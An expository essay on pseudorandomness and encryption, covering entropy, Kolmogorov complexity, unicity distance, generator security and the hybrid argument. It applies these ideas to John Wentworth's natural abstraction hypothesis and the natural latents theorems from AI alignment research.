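# Pseudorandomness and encryption: real structure that bounded observers cannot see

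## The question and the ideas it needs

Data are pseudorandom if they come from a short, fixed recipe and yet look random to anyone with realistic computing power. *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness* (Goldreich, 2001) defines a distribution as pseudorandom if no efficient procedure can tell it apart from the uniform distribution, in which every string of a given length is equally likely. Modern encryption relies on the same effect. A ciphertext (an encrypted message) contains everything the sender wrote, which a reader with the key can quickly recover, but it looks random to a reader without the key.

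Cryptographers study pseudorandom data to keep secrets. Such data also bear on the older and vaguer question of what makes one description of a system the natural one. On some accounts, the natural description consists of the information that the system's parts share. Pseudorandom strings are a hard case for these accounts because their parts can share a great deal of information that no realistic observer could extract.

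### Two boxes of data

Imagine two boxes of data. The first holds the position and velocity of every molecule in a litre of gas at room temperature, which is six numbers for each of some 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A physicist who knows the amount of gas needs only its temperature and volume to work out the pressure on the walls and most of what the gas will do on a human scale. These two quantities are also easy to find. The temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, so an observer who samples ten thousand of them can estimate it to within about one per cent, and a second observer who samples a different ten thousand at the other end of the container gets nearly the same answer.

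The second box holds 768 bits that a program printed from a seed, a string of 128 bits that somebody chose by tossing a coin. The program is a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches a short seed into a longer string that no observer of realistic power can tell from coin tosses. The seed is a short summary of these bits, too. In one respect it is a better summary than the temperature, which leaves out nearly everything about the individual molecules, because anybody who holds the seed and the program can reprint all 768 bits exactly. But an observer of realistic power can't work out the seed from the bits. Counting the ones gives about 384, give or take fourteen or so, as with a fair coin. Searching for repeated patterns or training a neural network on many such printouts will do no better.

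### Measuring information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, uses the standard formula

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses seldom surprise anyone. For 768 tosses of a fair coin the entropy is 768 bits. The generator's output has at most 128, since chance enters only through the seed. Put another way, the generator can print at most one in 2⁶⁴⁰ of all the strings of that length.

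Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Each toss alone is equally likely to land heads or tails, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. The two tosses together have an entropy of about 1.68 bits rather than 2, so their mutual information is about 0.32 bits. An observer who sees the first toss land heads should raise their probability of heads on the second from 50% to 82%.

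Once the gambler knows which coin it is, the first toss no longer helps predict the second. The tosses are conditionally independent given the coin. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if learning one adds nothing about the other once the third is known. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z). *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the example of many rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium behave in much the same way, because the molecules in one chunk carry information about those in another only through the temperature.

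Entropy describes a source of strings and the probability it gives each one, while the Kolmogorov complexity of a single string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. Most strings have no such program. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The output of a generator is one of the exceptions, because "run this generator on this seed" is a program for it. If the output is only 768 bits long, the generator's own code could be long enough to cancel the saving, but if the same generator prints a million bits from the same seed, the length of the code hardly matters.

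Fortnow describes how this measure can separate the structure in a string from its noise. The description has two parts, a program that describes a set containing the string and the string's position in that set. The simplest set for which the two lengths add up to no more than the string's complexity captures the structure, and the position is the random remainder. For the gas, the set would be, loosely, all the arrangements of molecules with a given temperature and volume. No procedure finds the best set in every case. A time-bounded version of Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs that run fast, which excludes many exotic compressions. It still counts the short program that contains the seed, because the generator runs in a fraction of a second, but that program is hard to find.

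### Measuring computation

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient, or polynomial-time, when the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Averaging n numbers takes about n steps, and comparing every pair among n records takes about n². Trying every seed of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, which outgrows every fixed power of n. When n doubles from 128 to 256, n² quadruples, while 2ⁿ grows by a factor of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even at 128 bits, a machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

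The definition is a convention that fits practice only roughly. A procedure with n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient although nobody could run it. Strictly, the definition does not apply to a single generator with 128-bit seeds, only to a family of generators with increasingly long seeds. Theorists accept this because the convention makes proofs possible. Goldreich notes that they have also applied the idea to other classes of procedures.

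A bounded observer can run any computation, however clever, as long as it is efficient. Fortnow places machine-learning systems within this limit. He argues that a network's layers alone do little computation, but a model that writes down intermediate steps, or writes and runs code, can carry out any polynomial-time procedure.

Encryption uses a key much as a generator uses a seed. Suppose Ann and Ben share a key, and Ann wants to send Ben the four bits 1011. Both feed the key to the same generator and get, say, 0110. Ann flips each bit of her message where the generator gave a 1, and sends the ciphertext 1101. Ben flips the same bits back and reads 1011. If Ann had used coin tosses instead of the generator's output, the ciphertext would have been perfectly random to an eavesdropper. So an eavesdropper who noticed any pattern in the ciphertext Ann actually sent would have found a way to tell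 the generator's output from coin tosses.

### Three reasons for seeing no structure

When an observer studies some data and finds no structure, the simplest explanation is that there is none. For example, a record of 768 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and the observer won't find one with more data or more thought.

An observer may also miss real structure because they have too little data. A coin's bias is real, but three tosses barely constrain it. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that a thousand tosses determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so an observer who cannot yet see it needs more tosses.

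Pseudorandomness and encryption pose a different problem, because the observer has all the data but cannot do the computation. The 768 bits are more than enough to identify the seed. If a wrong seed has only a random chance of printing the same string, the expected number of wrong seeds that fit is 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻⁷⁶⁸, or 2⁻⁶⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. An observer with unlimited computing power could find the right seed by trying them all. A bounded observer would gain nothing even from a longer printout, since a million more bits from the same seed would look like a million more coin tosses. Fortnow proves a version of this for machine learning. He considers models that can be evaluated efficiently and that give every outcome at least some small probability. Among these, the model that best fits a generator's output must be very close to the uniform distribution, so the learner makes nearly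 the same predictions as it would for a coin.

The distinction is old. In a passage that Fortnow quotes, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace attributed human uncertainty to ignorance of causes, to their complexity and to "the imperfection of analysis". The first is a lack of data, while the last is a failure to work out what the data already imply.

An observer who has found nothing often cannot tell which explanation applies. In 1868 Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, called a method of encryption known as the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable". He had reason to think so. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* recounts that mathematicians had been trying to break it for more than three centuries. But a German infantry officer, Friedrich Kasiski, had already broken it. The evidence that modern generators are secure is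 far better than it was for the Vigenère cipher, but nobody has proved that any of them hides its seed from every efficient procedure. Cryptographers assume that some do, and the claims about the second box depend on that assumption.

### Where the question comes from

The question of whether the seed is the natural summary of a printout arises in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and particularly in the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Cryptographers have little reason to ask it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis concerns abstractions, the short high-level summaries that minds use because the world is too detailed to track. In Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the hypothesis into three parts: many kinds of agent shaped by evolution or training will converge on roughly the same abstractions;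 these are mostly the ones people already use; and they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, since little of what happens in any small region of the world makes a predictable difference far away. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves.

If the hypothesis is true, an AI system should contain concepts that people could recognise and perhaps use to direct it. Wentworth's favourite evidence is that a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has eight million bits, and a learner that considered every possible rule for sorting such images would need something like 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled examples. So the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts, and other people must have nearly the same list. The evidence from neural networks is more mixed. *Natural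 Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of the programme, cites evidence that researchers can often align the internal representations of different networks, but also a study in which separate training runs of one language model generalised differently.

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that minds converge on natural abstractions from the claim that these abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that an observer can recover from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer can work out the speed of a turning gear from any small patch of the metal. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell formalize this idea as the natural latent, a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can determine from any one of them.

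Chan, Lang and Jenner conclude that information theory by itself cannot state what the hypothesis needs, which is that one mind's concepts should be fairly easy to translate into another's. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function that reshuffles the strings of a given length and is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. When it is applied to a random 128-bit string, the input and output determine each other, so their mutual information is the full 128 bits. Yet someone who has only the output has no practical way to recover the input. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a theorem that gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's, but it puts no limit on what the agents can compute, and a function can exist without anyone being able to compute it in a practical amount of time.

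Wentworth told Filan that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting everything on the way out, with "total noise in the middle". Optimal behaviour alone therefore does not force a system to have concepts that anyone else could read. Wentworth expects the need for strategies that still work when conditions change a little to push systems towards readable concepts.

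The first question is whether hidden structure such as the seed counts against the accounts that ignore computation, and if so, against which of their claims. A defender can reply that the seed exists, that the parts of the printout do share it, and that a failure to find it is due to the observer's limits. A critic can answer that a summary nobody could ever find is not what anyone meant by a natural concept. The answer may depend on the claim, since a claim about what information the parts share may be true even if a claim about what minds will learn is false.

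Somebody designed the generator, so we also need to ask whether such structure arises without a designer. Perhaps only cryptographers produce data like this, in which case a theory of how minds divide up the natural world might reasonably set it aside as a curiosity. The gas in the first box gives some reason to doubt this. The exact state of its molecules depends on their exact state an hour ago, but billions of collisions per second have scrambled that dependence so thoroughly that nobody can unscramble it. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* goes further and attributes the second law, the rule that entropy tends to increase, to the combination of processes that nobody can predict faster than by running them and observers with bounded computing power. If that is right, the past of every warm object is hidden from us in something like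 the way a generator's seed is. The analogy doesn't settle whether the likeness is close enough to matter, which is an empirical and mathematical question.

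## Stating what redundancy-based accounts claim

The idea that a system's natural summary is the information its parts share has at least three mathematical forms. Wentworth developed them between 2021 and 2025, the last with David Lorell. He meant all three to identify the same quantities, such as the temperature of a gas or the speed of a gear, but they rest on different premises.

### Information that travels far

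Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* starts from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Write M₀ for the original message and Mₙ for what the n-th player hears. Each player hears only the player before, so Mₙ₊₁ depends on the earlier messages only through Mₙ. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).

No player can know more about the original message than the player before did. Mutual information cannot fall below zero, so if it starts out finite it must approach some limit. Once it is close to that limit, each further step can lose only a little. Wentworth concludes that over long distances, players either pass information on almost perfectly or lose it.

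If the message is a single yes or no and each player gets it wrong one time in ten, the first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original, the second has 0.32 and the tenth has about 0.008. But if the players garble the words of a longer message and always keep its length, the last player still knows how long the original was.

Wentworth then asks what a perfect step looks like. Let fₙ(m) be the probabilities that a listener who heard m should give to each possible original message. If the step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses nothing about M₀, then

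P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

The left-hand equality holds because the later message depends on the original only through the earlier one, and the right-hand equality holds because the step lost nothing. So two neighbouring players always end up with the same probabilities:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

Wentworth calls an equation of this kind a deterministic constraint. Only deterministic constraints can carry information without loss, so only they can carry it indefinitely. The functions may differ from one step to the next. Players who each encode the message in their own way still conserve it, as long as some function undoes each code. Wentworth's example is a toaster that warms the air around it. Each layer of air is predictably cooler than the one inside it, so an observer some distance away can correct for the difference.

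The toaster example also shows how he applies the game to physics. Interactions are local, so any influence of the toaster on a distant thermometer has to pass through every layer of air in between, and these layers correspond to the players. The layers can also be moments in time. For a gas in a sealed box, the energy, volume and number of molecules stay the same over time, while chaotic collisions leave an observer unable to predict anything else about the gas.

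Few quantities in nature stay exactly constant, and Wentworth allows for constraints that become exact only in the limit. In his example, somebody cuts two pieces of string to match a third, then throws the third away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, so that the n-th generation has 2ⁿ strings. Suppose each cut has an independent error, typically 1 mm. If each generation were a single copy of the last, the hundredth would typically be 10 mm off. With doubling, the errors within a large generation mostly cancel, so its average length is close to the previous generation's. The averages of the tenth and eleventh generations typically differ by about 0.02 mm. Over n generations, the average typically strays from the original length by about √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) mm, which is always less than 1 mm. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves averaging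 of this kind, but he has not proved it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a rigorous version in *Natural Abstractions*, proving that fₙ(Mₙ) converges as n grows, for chains of discrete variables or of continuous ones with a probability density. The limit is a probability distribution over the original message, and it need not be any shorter than the message. In Wentworth's examples a single number can replace this distribution, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a number exists.

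### Information that survives resampling

The telephone theorem yields a separate summary for each way of dividing the world into layers. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth looked for one summary that would serve for all of them. He starts with a collection of variables, such as the genomes of many people. He then repeatedly picks a variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. The redundant information is whatever information the final values still carry about the starting ones, written I(X⁰; X^∞), where X⁰ is all the variables at the start and X^∞ is all of them after the process has run indefinitely.

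A redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree. If a tenth of the others carry a mutation, the new one has about a 10% chance of carrying it. Resampling therefore preserves the common sequence and, roughly, the frequency of each mutation, but not which person had which mutation.

A smaller example is a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, resampling changes nothing, because each variable can be recovered exactly from the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, errors accumulate as they did in the whispered yes or no. After twenty resamplings, the pair retains less than a thousandth of a bit of information about its initial state.

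Statisticians already use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about it that persists for many steps.

How slowly this happens depends on the size of the system. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and n independent measurements of it, each with a typical error σ. Each round of Wentworth's resampling redraws the length and then all the measurements, which moves their average by an amount on the order of σ/√n. With 10,000 measurements, a hundred rounds shift the average by only about 0.14σ, but a million rounds shift it by about 14σ, and the original length can no longer be recovered. In a finite system where no combination of values is strictly impossible, all information about the starting values is eventually lost.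 Wentworth therefore considers infinitely large systems, where what survives depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. He says he is aiming for "physics-level rigor" and leaves these details to mathematicians.

His main claim is that, once an observer knows everything that resampling conserves, parts of the system that are far enough apart are independent. In a gear, for example, someone who already knows the speed of rotation learns nothing about the rattling of one patch of metal from the rattling of a distant patch. The core of his argument is that if every layer on its own determines some quantity, then resampling a variable in one layer cannot change that quantity, because the other layers still determine it. So any information that travels far must also survive resampling.

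These results are less secure than the telephone theorem. Wentworth's argument depends on interactions between variables remaining local after the observer learns the conserved quantities. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that he later told them his proof of this step was wrong. They also only sketched the link between the two definitions, and weren't sure the sketch could be made into a proof. Wentworth was less confident in these formulas than in most of the programme's other claims.

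### Natural latents

The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell needs neither infinite systems nor a notion of distance. It concerns a latent Λ and a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ, and it imposes two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(xₙ | λ).

Redundancy requires each part on its own to determine the latent, so there must be functions f₁, …, fₙ such that

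Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

A latent is natural if it meets both conditions. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, but the patches also share the lighting, so conditioning on the colour alone may not make them independent. For mediation, X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The proof below uses this trivial mediator.

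Some systems have no natural latent. When there are two parts, an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the parts are independent given that shared value. Two sealed envelopes that each contain a copy of the same playing card and a separate random number meet both conditions, with the card as the latent. The coin toss and its unreliable record do not, because all four combinations of toss and record can occur. The only functions that always agree are therefore constants, and the toss and record are still correlated given a constant.

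Exact cases are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors:

D( P(x, λ) ‖ P(λ) P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(xₙ | λ) ) ≤ ε_med

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

Here x stands for all the parts together, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data with a code designed for the wrong distribution. With two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information that remains between them once the latent is known, I(X₁;X₂|Λ). H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. If the coin toss serves as the latent for itself and its record, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, which is large for a latent with only one bit of entropy.

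A biased die does better. In the simplest case it has two faces, so it is a coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000, and each batch is one part. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Redundancy is harder, because no batch determines the bias exactly. If Carol rounds the bias to the nearest hundredth, she still has more than two bits of uncertainty about the rounded value after seeing one batch. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, about a third of a bit remains. But the rounded value no longer mediates perfectly. Biases of 0.46 and 0.54 both round to 0.5, and the first batch would still help her guess which one her coin has. Coarser rounding therefore makes the latent easier to recover from each batch but worse at mediating between them.

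Wentworth and Lorell work out a very coarse case, the median of a batch, which records only whether most tosses were heads. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the median of the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, where the two medians may well differ.

The result also depends on what Carol treats as a part. If each toss is its own part, redundancy fails badly, because a single toss reveals little about the bias. The paper's error bounds also get worse with more parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observations into a few large chunks, as Carol did.

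### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

These conditions are meant to settle when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the first agent's concepts. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data, X₁ and X₂, and both models assign the same probability to every possible observation. Their latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, may differ, but each mediates between X₁ and X₂ in its own model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

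The "if" half follows from their central theorem, that any redundant variable Λ′ is a function of any latent Λ that mediates. For a fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so they always agree, which independent variables can do only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′. Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so hers is a function of his.

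The "only if" half holds because X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate between X₁ and X₂. Bob could use either one as his latent, and Alice's guarantee would then require hers to be a function of it. Her latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem tolerates errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams, but it also follows from a short calculation, which gives

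H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Seeing X₁ would leave at most H(Λ′ | X₁) of the uncertainty about Λ′. The uncertainty it removes is at most the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, plus the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing X₂. In Wentworth and Lorell's notation, the total is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. For Carol's coin this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so anyone who knows the bias can very nearly predict the median. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the redundancy terms is zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

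Every mediator therefore contains at least the information in a natural latent, and a natural latent contains everything that is redundant across the parts. For two pieces of a spinning gear, a complete record of the metal between them would determine the speed of rotation, and the speed determines whether the gear is turning faster than once a second. Any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept if both of their latents are natural. Wentworth and Lorell also apply this to science. A physicist who uses natural latents can be sure that a later theory will contain them if it makes the same predictions about the parts and fully explains how the parts are related.

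The proof also shows how Bob could carry out the translation. Given a value of his latent, he can draw any X₁ that his model allows and apply f₁ to it. In the exact case, every such X₁ gives the same answer. So the translation takes little computation if drawing samples and computing f₁ both take little computation.

### Claims that go beyond the theorems

Nothing so far implies that any mind uses natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that minds do. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and must pass what it knows through a narrow channel, will tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when any one of its inputs fails will tend to track information available from many of them. A natural latent suits both systems. They describe this as an intuitive expectation, not a theorem.

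*Natural Abstractions* lists further claims that the programme needs. One is that most information in our universe is not redundant, because little of it travels far. If nearly all information were redundant, it would be unremarkable that natural abstractions are redundant too. Another is that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set, which redundancy alone does not imply. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, so any combination of them is too. One such combination is the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature, but nobody thinks in those terms. Wentworth therefore claims only that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, and not every such function is a natural abstraction.

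### What the theorems assume and what they leave out

The theorems assume the following.

1. Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian reasoners. Each has a probability for every combination of observations and latents, and draws every conclusion that follows from those probabilities.
2. They have the same predictive distribution over X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
3. They divide the data into the same parts.
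4. Bob's latent explains all of the dependence between the parts, or nearly all of it in the approximate version. The theorem does not cover an agent who leaves much of that dependence unexplained.
5. Each part alone determines Alice's latent, at least approximately. Many systems have no latent that both does this and mediates.
6. For the telephone theorem, each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it, and the conclusion holds in the limit of many layers. The resampling results need infinitely many variables, and their proofs are incomplete.

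They leave out the following.

7. The length of the summary. A latent can satisfy every condition and still be as long as the data.
8. How an agent comes to have the right predictive distribution, and how much data and computation that takes.
9. How an agent would find a natural latent when one exists, and whether it would use the latent once it had it.
10. The cost of computing the functions. Like the translation theorem, the redundancy condition and the telephone theorem set no limit on it. H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 holds however long the function from Xᵢ to Λ takes to evaluate. In Wentworth's own examples the functions are cheap ones, such as averages. In *The Telephone Theorem* he expected that searching for local constraints would be much easier than computing long-range probabilities directly, but the theorem does not establish this. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has a list of unfinished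 business that includes deterministic computation, which he said "makes things tricky", and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that an agent could in principle work out from what it already knows.

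## Constructing data whose structure cannot be found

The redundancy condition and the translation theorem concern only whether certain functions exist. To test them, we need data in which the functions exist but take too much computation to evaluate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, provided half of the method for constructing such data. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives a way to estimate how much ciphertext an eavesdropper with unlimited time needs before only one meaning is possible.

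### How much ciphertext fixes the message

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has 26 keys. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts five letters that one key decrypts to "river" and another to "arena". Nothing in the ciphertext favours either reading. With a full sentence, the eavesdropper could almost always identify the right key, because all the wrong keys would produce gibberish.

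Longer keys need more text, but not much more. English stored in 8-bit characters carries only about 1.2 bits of information per character, because most strings of characters are not English. The other 6.8 bits are redundancy. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into something like a random string, and a random string of n characters reads as English with a probability of roughly 2^(−6.8n). If the key has 128 bits, the expected number of wrong keys that still give readable English is therefore about

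2^(128 − 6.8n).

*Cryptography*, a standard textbook, calls these spurious keys. With ten characters of ciphertext there are about 2⁶⁰ of them, and the message could be almost anything. With nineteen there is on average less than one. With twenty-five, the chance that even one exists is about one in four trillion. The crossover point is the unicity distance,

U = H(K)/D,

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per character. Here it is 128/6.8, or about 18.8 characters. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, tabulates the distance for other key lengths. It is 8.2 characters for the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), once the US government's standard cipher, and 37.6 for 256-bit keys. Each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys to search, but the eavesdropper needs only another seventh of a character to pin the key down.

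The formula also shows when a message really is ambiguous. If the key is as long as the message, it adds 8 bits per character, more than the redundancy per character. There are then 2^(1.2n) readable decryptions, the same as the number of English messages of that length. This is the one-time pad, and its ciphertext reveals nothing except the length. A short key is also safe if the message has no redundancy. If Ann encrypts coin tosses, every key turns the ciphertext into a plausible string of coin tosses.

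For every cipher except the one-time pad, a modest amount of ciphertext determines the message, so the structure is there in the information-theoretic sense. Schneier points out that this amount, the unicity distance, is not how much text a codebreaker needs in practice. Information theory shows that these ciphers can be broken in principle, but complexity theory is needed to say whether anyone could break them in a feasible amount of time.

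### A generator that hides nothing

A short seed always leaves traces in a long output. To hide them, a generator must make the traces expensive to follow, and simple generators fail to do this. One old recipe multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after division by a third. For example,

x′ = 3x + 5 mod 31

starting from the seed 7 gives 26, 21, 6, 23, 12, 10 and so on. The sequence looks disorderly, and it visits 30 of the 31 possible values once each before it repeats.

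An observer who knows the form of the rule and the number 31, but neither constant, can work out both constants from the first three outputs. If a is the multiplier and b is the added constant, then 21 = 26a + b and 6 = 21a + b, both up to multiples of 31. Subtracting gives 15 = 5a, so a = 3, and substituting back gives b = 5. The observer can then predict the next output, 23, and run the rule backwards to the seed.

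Hiding the modulus hardly helps. Each difference between neighbouring outputs is three times the one before, up to multiples of 31. The first five differences are −5, −15, 17, −11 and −2. For any three in a row, the product of the outer two minus the square of the middle one must be a multiple of 31. This gives −310, −124 and −155, whose greatest common divisor is 31, the hidden modulus. The same arithmetic takes a fraction of a second for numbers hundreds of digits long, so a bigger seed wouldn't make the generator secure.

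The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published in 1998, is much harder to fault. It is the default random number generator in Python's standard library, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, and passes most of the usual statistical tests. But each bit it outputs is the parity of a fixed set of bits in its internal state (1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise). An observer who collects 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can undo the final scrambling step, reconstruct the entire state and predict every later output.

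Most statistical tests check for patterns that somebody thought of in advance, such as too many ones or overly long runs. The Mersenne Twister has a different kind of structure, which an observer who knows where to look can find easily. Passing some tests is therefore only weak evidence that data would pass others.

### Passing every efficient test

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and independently Andrew Yao, dealt with this problem in 1982 by considering all efficient tests at once. Let A be any efficient procedure that reads a string and either accepts or rejects it, possibly with the help of coin tosses. A generator G that stretches ℓ-bit seeds into n-bit strings is pseudorandom if every such A satisfies

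|Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(r) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Here s is a random seed, r is a string of n coin tosses, and A = 1 means that the test accepts. The term negl(n) is negligible, meaning that it eventually drops below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k. The left-hand side is the test's advantage. More generally, two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from one almost exactly as often as samples from the other. Fortnow also gives the test a polynomial amount of advice prepared beforehand, which he compares to the weights of a trained neural network.

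The attack on 3x + 5 is a test of this kind. It solves for the two constants from the first three numbers and accepts if the fourth number fits. It always accepts the generator's output but accepts random numbers about once in 31 tries, so its advantage is about 0.97.

Every generator fails some inefficient test, such as one that tries all the seeds and accepts if any of them produces the string. The definition must therefore limit the test's computation. It must also allow a tiny advantage, because even a limited test can try some of the seeds. Trying 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ seeds, for example, gives an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁸.

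### From any detectable pattern to a guess at one bit

Blum and Micali required instead that nobody who has seen the first bits of the output can efficiently guess the next one with odds noticeably better than even. Yao proved that the two requirements are equivalent, although Blum and Micali's directly rules out only one kind of test.

One direction is easy, because a procedure that predicts the next bit can be turned into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from random strings. Suppose a procedure correctly guesses the generator's tenth bit from the first nine 60% of the time. A test can run the procedure and accept when the guess is right. It accepts the generator's output 60% of the time and random strings 50% of the time.

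The other direction uses the hybrid argument, which cryptographers have relied on ever since. Suppose a test A has an advantage of ε against G, and suppose that it accepts G's output more often than random strings. Define a chain of distributions H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ, where a sample from Hᵢ takes its first i bits from G's output and the rest from coin tosses. H₀ is then completely random and Hₙ is the real output. Write pᵢ for the probability that A accepts a sample from Hᵢ. Since

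pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = ε,

at least one of the n steps must be ε/n or larger. The two hybrids on either side of that step differ only in bit i, which comes from the generator in one and from a coin in the other. So A must be sensitive to that bit.

This gives a way to guess it. The observer takes the first i − 1 bits, tosses a coin to get a candidate b for bit i, fills in the remaining places with more coin tosses, and runs A. If A accepts, the observer guesses b, and otherwise guesses the opposite. The guess is right with a probability of exactly

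1/2 + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁),

which is at least 1/2 + ε/n.

To check the formula, take a four-bit generator whose first three bits are random and whose last bit makes the number of ones even. The test "accept if the number of ones is even" always accepts the generator's output and accepts a random string half the time. The values p₀ to p₃ are all 1/2 and p₄ is 1, so the whole advantage comes from the last step. The formula gives a success rate of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is correct because the first three bits determine the last.

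In a real generator, the loss by a factor of n can be large. For 768 bits, a test with an advantage of 0.1 implies only that there is a way to guess some bit with a probability of about 0.50013. But n is polynomial, so a non-negligible advantage still gives a success rate that exceeds one half by a non-negligible amount.

Because of the theorem, a designer only has to make each bit unpredictable, and need not anticipate every pattern an observer might look for. The order of the bits doesn't matter, because a test can rearrange its input first. An observer who has half of a pseudorandom printout therefore cannot efficiently guess any bit in the other half with noticeably better than even odds.

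The hybrid argument also shows how to get a long output from a generator that adds just one bit. Each round stretches a 128-bit seed to 129 bits, outputs one of them, and uses the other 128 as the next seed, so a million rounds give a million bits. The argument replaces the rounds with coin tosses one at a time. A test that could detect any single replacement could also distinguish the one-bit generator's output from random bits. So if no feasible test has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰ against one round, none has an advantage above about 2⁻⁴⁰ against the million bits. By the same reasoning, a thousand outputs from independent seeds look like a thousand random strings to any feasible test, so collecting more samples is little help.

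### Turning a hard function into a generator

All of this needs one generator to begin with. The simplest construction starts from a one-way permutation f, the function that served earlier as an example of mutual information that nobody can use. Choose two random strings s and r of the same length. Then print

f(s), r, and one more bit, ⟨s, r⟩,

where ⟨s, r⟩ is the parity of those bits of s that sit where r has a 1. If s = 1011 and r = 0110, the selected bits are 0 and 1, and the parity is 1. With 128-bit strings, the input has 256 bits and the output has 257.

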